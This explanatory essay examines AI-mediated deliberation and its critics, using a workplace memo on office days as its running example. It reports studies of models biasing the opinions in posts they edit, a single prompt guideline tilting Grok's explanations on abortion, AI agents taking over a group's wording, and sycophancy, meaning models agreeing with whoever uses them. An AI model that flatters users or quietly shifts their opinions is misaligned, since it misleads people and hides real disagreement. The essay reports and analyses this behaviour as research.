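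Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, moved Twitter posts toward support on every subject except atheism, where it moved them toward opposition. The other models mostly showed similar patterns. A model's bias as an editor correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions it expressed when asked directly, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. An employer therefore can't find out how a model will edit comments about home working by asking its opinion of home working. It would be better to show the edited comments to the staff who wrote them.

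A small bias can grow when people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly combines their original opinion with what others appear to think:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions the person sees

Here λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into m × x + (1 − m) × ν, where ν is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged and m shows how much of the writer's own opinion survives. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

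final shift = bias from one edit × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.7, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. One edit moves the average by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the final shift is about 0.086.

The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the biases they had measured in Gemma. Across a range of settings, the largest final shift was 8.9 times the bias from a single edit, with 60 per cent of users relying on the model to edit their posts. This result assumes that people respond as the formula describes for 100 rounds. A bias has far less opportunity to build up in a memo that is revised twice. The risk is greater if staff use the same assistant for every message they send one another.

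A company can also introduce a bias through its own steering prompt. X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok for context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature for 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 claims from Grok. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it. Most of the claims about pro-life posts supported the post's position, and 4 per cent opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated that the gap in support was 24 percentage points.

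They then removed the four guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. Removing the one that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives" closed most of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This was a small test on one subject, and another model classified the claims, but it shows how much a single sentence in a prompt can affect the output. The researchers could trace the effect because X publishes its prompt.

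### When AI agents join the group

Models can also influence a group as members, for example if an employer adds simulated colleagues to a discussion among real staff. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the members were paired at random and described the same abstract shape in writing. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

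The table shows how similar the descriptions were in the final round, with 1 meaning that they were identical.

| AI agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement but settled on different kinds of description. The group with 3 agents chose comparisons with real things, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 chose geometric terms such as "triangle" and "square". The people in the 18-agent group were also less satisfied with the final description. Strong agreement therefore doesn't show whose words a group has adopted, or whether its human members like them.

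Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their similarity. Agents built on the same model start with similar descriptions and change them less than people do, so people keep seeing the same wording and drift toward it. When the researchers used a weaker model for the group with eight agents, its descriptions varied more from round to round, and the group's final similarity rose from 0.534 to 0.725.

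The paper reports that agents contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words when they made up a third of the group. This measure already adjusts for group size, so equal influence per head would give 50 per cent, and the agents' advantage is smaller than a comparison with their one-third share suggests. The sample sizes also imply that there was only one group for each number of agents, so some of the differences in the table may come from the particular people in each group.

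The participants also had no reason to care whether the shape was a rabbit. A parent is unlikely to give up a preferred nursery closing time as easily as a description of a shape. The experiment is better evidence that agents can take over a group's wording than that they can change its members' interests. For the memo, this favours using simulated staff to prepare questions beforehand and leaving the discussion to people.

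People were generally less willing to adopt a description they believed an AI had written, although this reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents. Labelling the agents might therefore help people keep their own wording, at least when there are few agents.

### Objections to agreement as the goal

Even if nobody manipulates the model and it introduces no bias, the Habermas Machine searches for a statement that people will endorse, and several critics think this is the wrong goal.

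Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that optimising a statement for agreement isn't deliberation. People who deal only with a machine never have to answer one another. Sætra thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind each other's positions, and that the machine removes this friction. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect people on the other side. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe the machine is neutral.

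The machine's developers have a partial answer in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, which reports that participants often said afterwards that they had learned about other views, and that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. But people can learn what someone thinks without respecting them, and the developers accept that trust between participants may matter when a policy has to work in practice. Researchers could test this by having some groups meet as well as use the machine, then checking months later how members regard one another and whether they have kept to the agreement.

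Another objection concerns Habermas's own view of consensus. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that the philosopher Alessandro Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the goal that should organise it. Presumably, people first have to agree on things like who may speak and that reasons count for more than rank, and can then have a good discussion even if they still disagree at the end. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it includes everyone's moral views.

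In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's design narrows the scope of politics and gives people a secondary role. In the experiments, the researchers chose the questions and the model wrote every statement.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* defends a more modest aim than full agreement. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it, and treats it as preparation for a negotiation or a vote. The manager and the parent might both accept that someone must answer the phones until half past five and that the nursery closes then. They need to accept that much to draw up a rota, but they can still disagree about who should answer the phones.

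This reply brings the developers closer to Volpe, since both now place some agreement before the decision. It also fits the memo, because a company can't have two sets of core hours for the same phone line. The developers also suggest a statement in the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". But the published experiments tested single statements of the group's shared opinion, so they don't show that people would endorse the more candid version as strongly.

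### Keeping the disagreement visible

Models tend to agree with whoever is using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this undermines pluralism even in a model whose answers cover every reasonable view. Suppose a model agrees with a parent who says fixed office days are unfair, then agrees with a manager who says they are essential. Its answers would be evenly split, but neither person would have encountered the other's argument.

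They propose three habits for models to adopt instead. Scoping means marking a view as one among several. Signalling means pointing out a conflict of values instead of smoothing it over. Repair means changing position because the user gives a new reason, not because the user insists. For example, the model has a reason to drop the phone rota if the receptionist shows that nobody rings after five, but not if the receptionist just complains three times.

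Vishwarupe and colleagues devised a score for the quality of such changes and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with samples of 198 and 100. Both models tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on repair. The test was small, and newer models may do better. Scoring also requires someone to decide which reasons are good enough, and the researchers acknowledge that people with different values may disagree.

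A statement can include everyone's concerns without showing that they disagree. In another part of the same work, Gudiño-Rosero used simulated Swiss members of parliament to write joint statements for their parties. The statements covered more of the views within a party than its press releases did, although mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. But a statement can present a minority's concern as the whole party's view, leaving voters unaware of the dispute. Gudiño-Rosero recommends stating the party's position and then listing the points on which its representatives disagree.

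Zaghouani builds this into a proposed system. Every draft must represent the main groups, include at least one criticism from a minority, and contain a "tension" line that names any unresolved conflict. The memo's line might read: "Managers and parents did not agree on cover between half past four and half past five." The system then scores each draft:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × minority coverage − δ × erasure

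Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinions, and erasure measures how much of the most important criticisms it leaves out. Suppose memo A omits the dispute about late cover and scores 0.80 for endorsement and 0.60 for erasure, while memo B mentions the dispute and scores 0.72 for endorsement and 0.10 for erasure. A ranks higher if only endorsement counts. If the total is 0.8 times endorsement minus 0.2 times erasure, B ranks higher, with about 0.56 to A's 0.52.

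People can inspect these weights and argue about them, as they can with the Habermas Machine's aggregation rule. But this lets them see only the last step, because a model still writes the drafts and predicts how people will rank them.

Giving extra weight to minority opinions also gives people a reason to present their own concern as a neglected one. Zaghouani's formula does this for opinions that are rare, distinctive or flagged as important by participants.

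Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause of a statement to the comments behind it so that people can check the result. The software would remove a comment, rewrite the statement and check whether the clause disappears. Because critique loops can produce different results from the same starting point, this test would need several runs with and without the comment. Participants could also challenge a clause that misrepresents them. Each would get three challenges per round, with more for people in small clusters.

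These safeguards conflict with privacy. In a group of five, tracing a clause to "a parent with a nursery place" identifies that parent, and publishing a dissent may also identify the dissenter. A parent who expects to be identified may soften the objection or leave it out. The employer could ask each dissenter to approve the tension line before it goes out. Zaghouani's system is an untested blueprint, so nobody knows whether staff would trust a memo more if it stated which disagreements remained unresolved.

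### Who has the authority to decide

Engineers could address many of these objections by building better detectors, testing models for bias when they edit, adding a line about unresolved conflicts, and measuring trust between participants. These changes would not settle who may choose the question, the participants and the weights, or whether management may ignore the answer.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise treating political problems as technical ones. They compare the Habermas Machine with the European Union's citizens' panels, in which they think organisers largely neutralised political conflict. Making the machine more accurate wouldn't resolve their objection. If the employer asks only how to arrange three office days, even a perfectly faithful summary of the replies gives staff no say in how many days they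 come in.

The developers answer that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can change or reject. They leave open who should train and run such a system. Zaghouani goes further and gives participants a veto over the final text. Before the discussion starts, their representatives and the facilitators would also sign a document that limits how far anyone can change the weights.

That would give staff real power, but a veto favors whoever preferred the old policy, which stays in force if staff reject the memo. Someone also has to choose the representatives.

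Users of a public platform have even less control. X's users didn't choose the guideline that tilted Grok's explanations. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's two main laws in this area, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, probably wouldn't prevent such biases.

Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They considered the idea without seeing any statements, so experience might change their minds. But if the sceptics stay away, unanimous approval from everyone else doesn't show what they would accept. The employer could offer them a meeting with a human mediator, and would then have to decide in advance how much their objections count against a memo the other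 staff have already approved.
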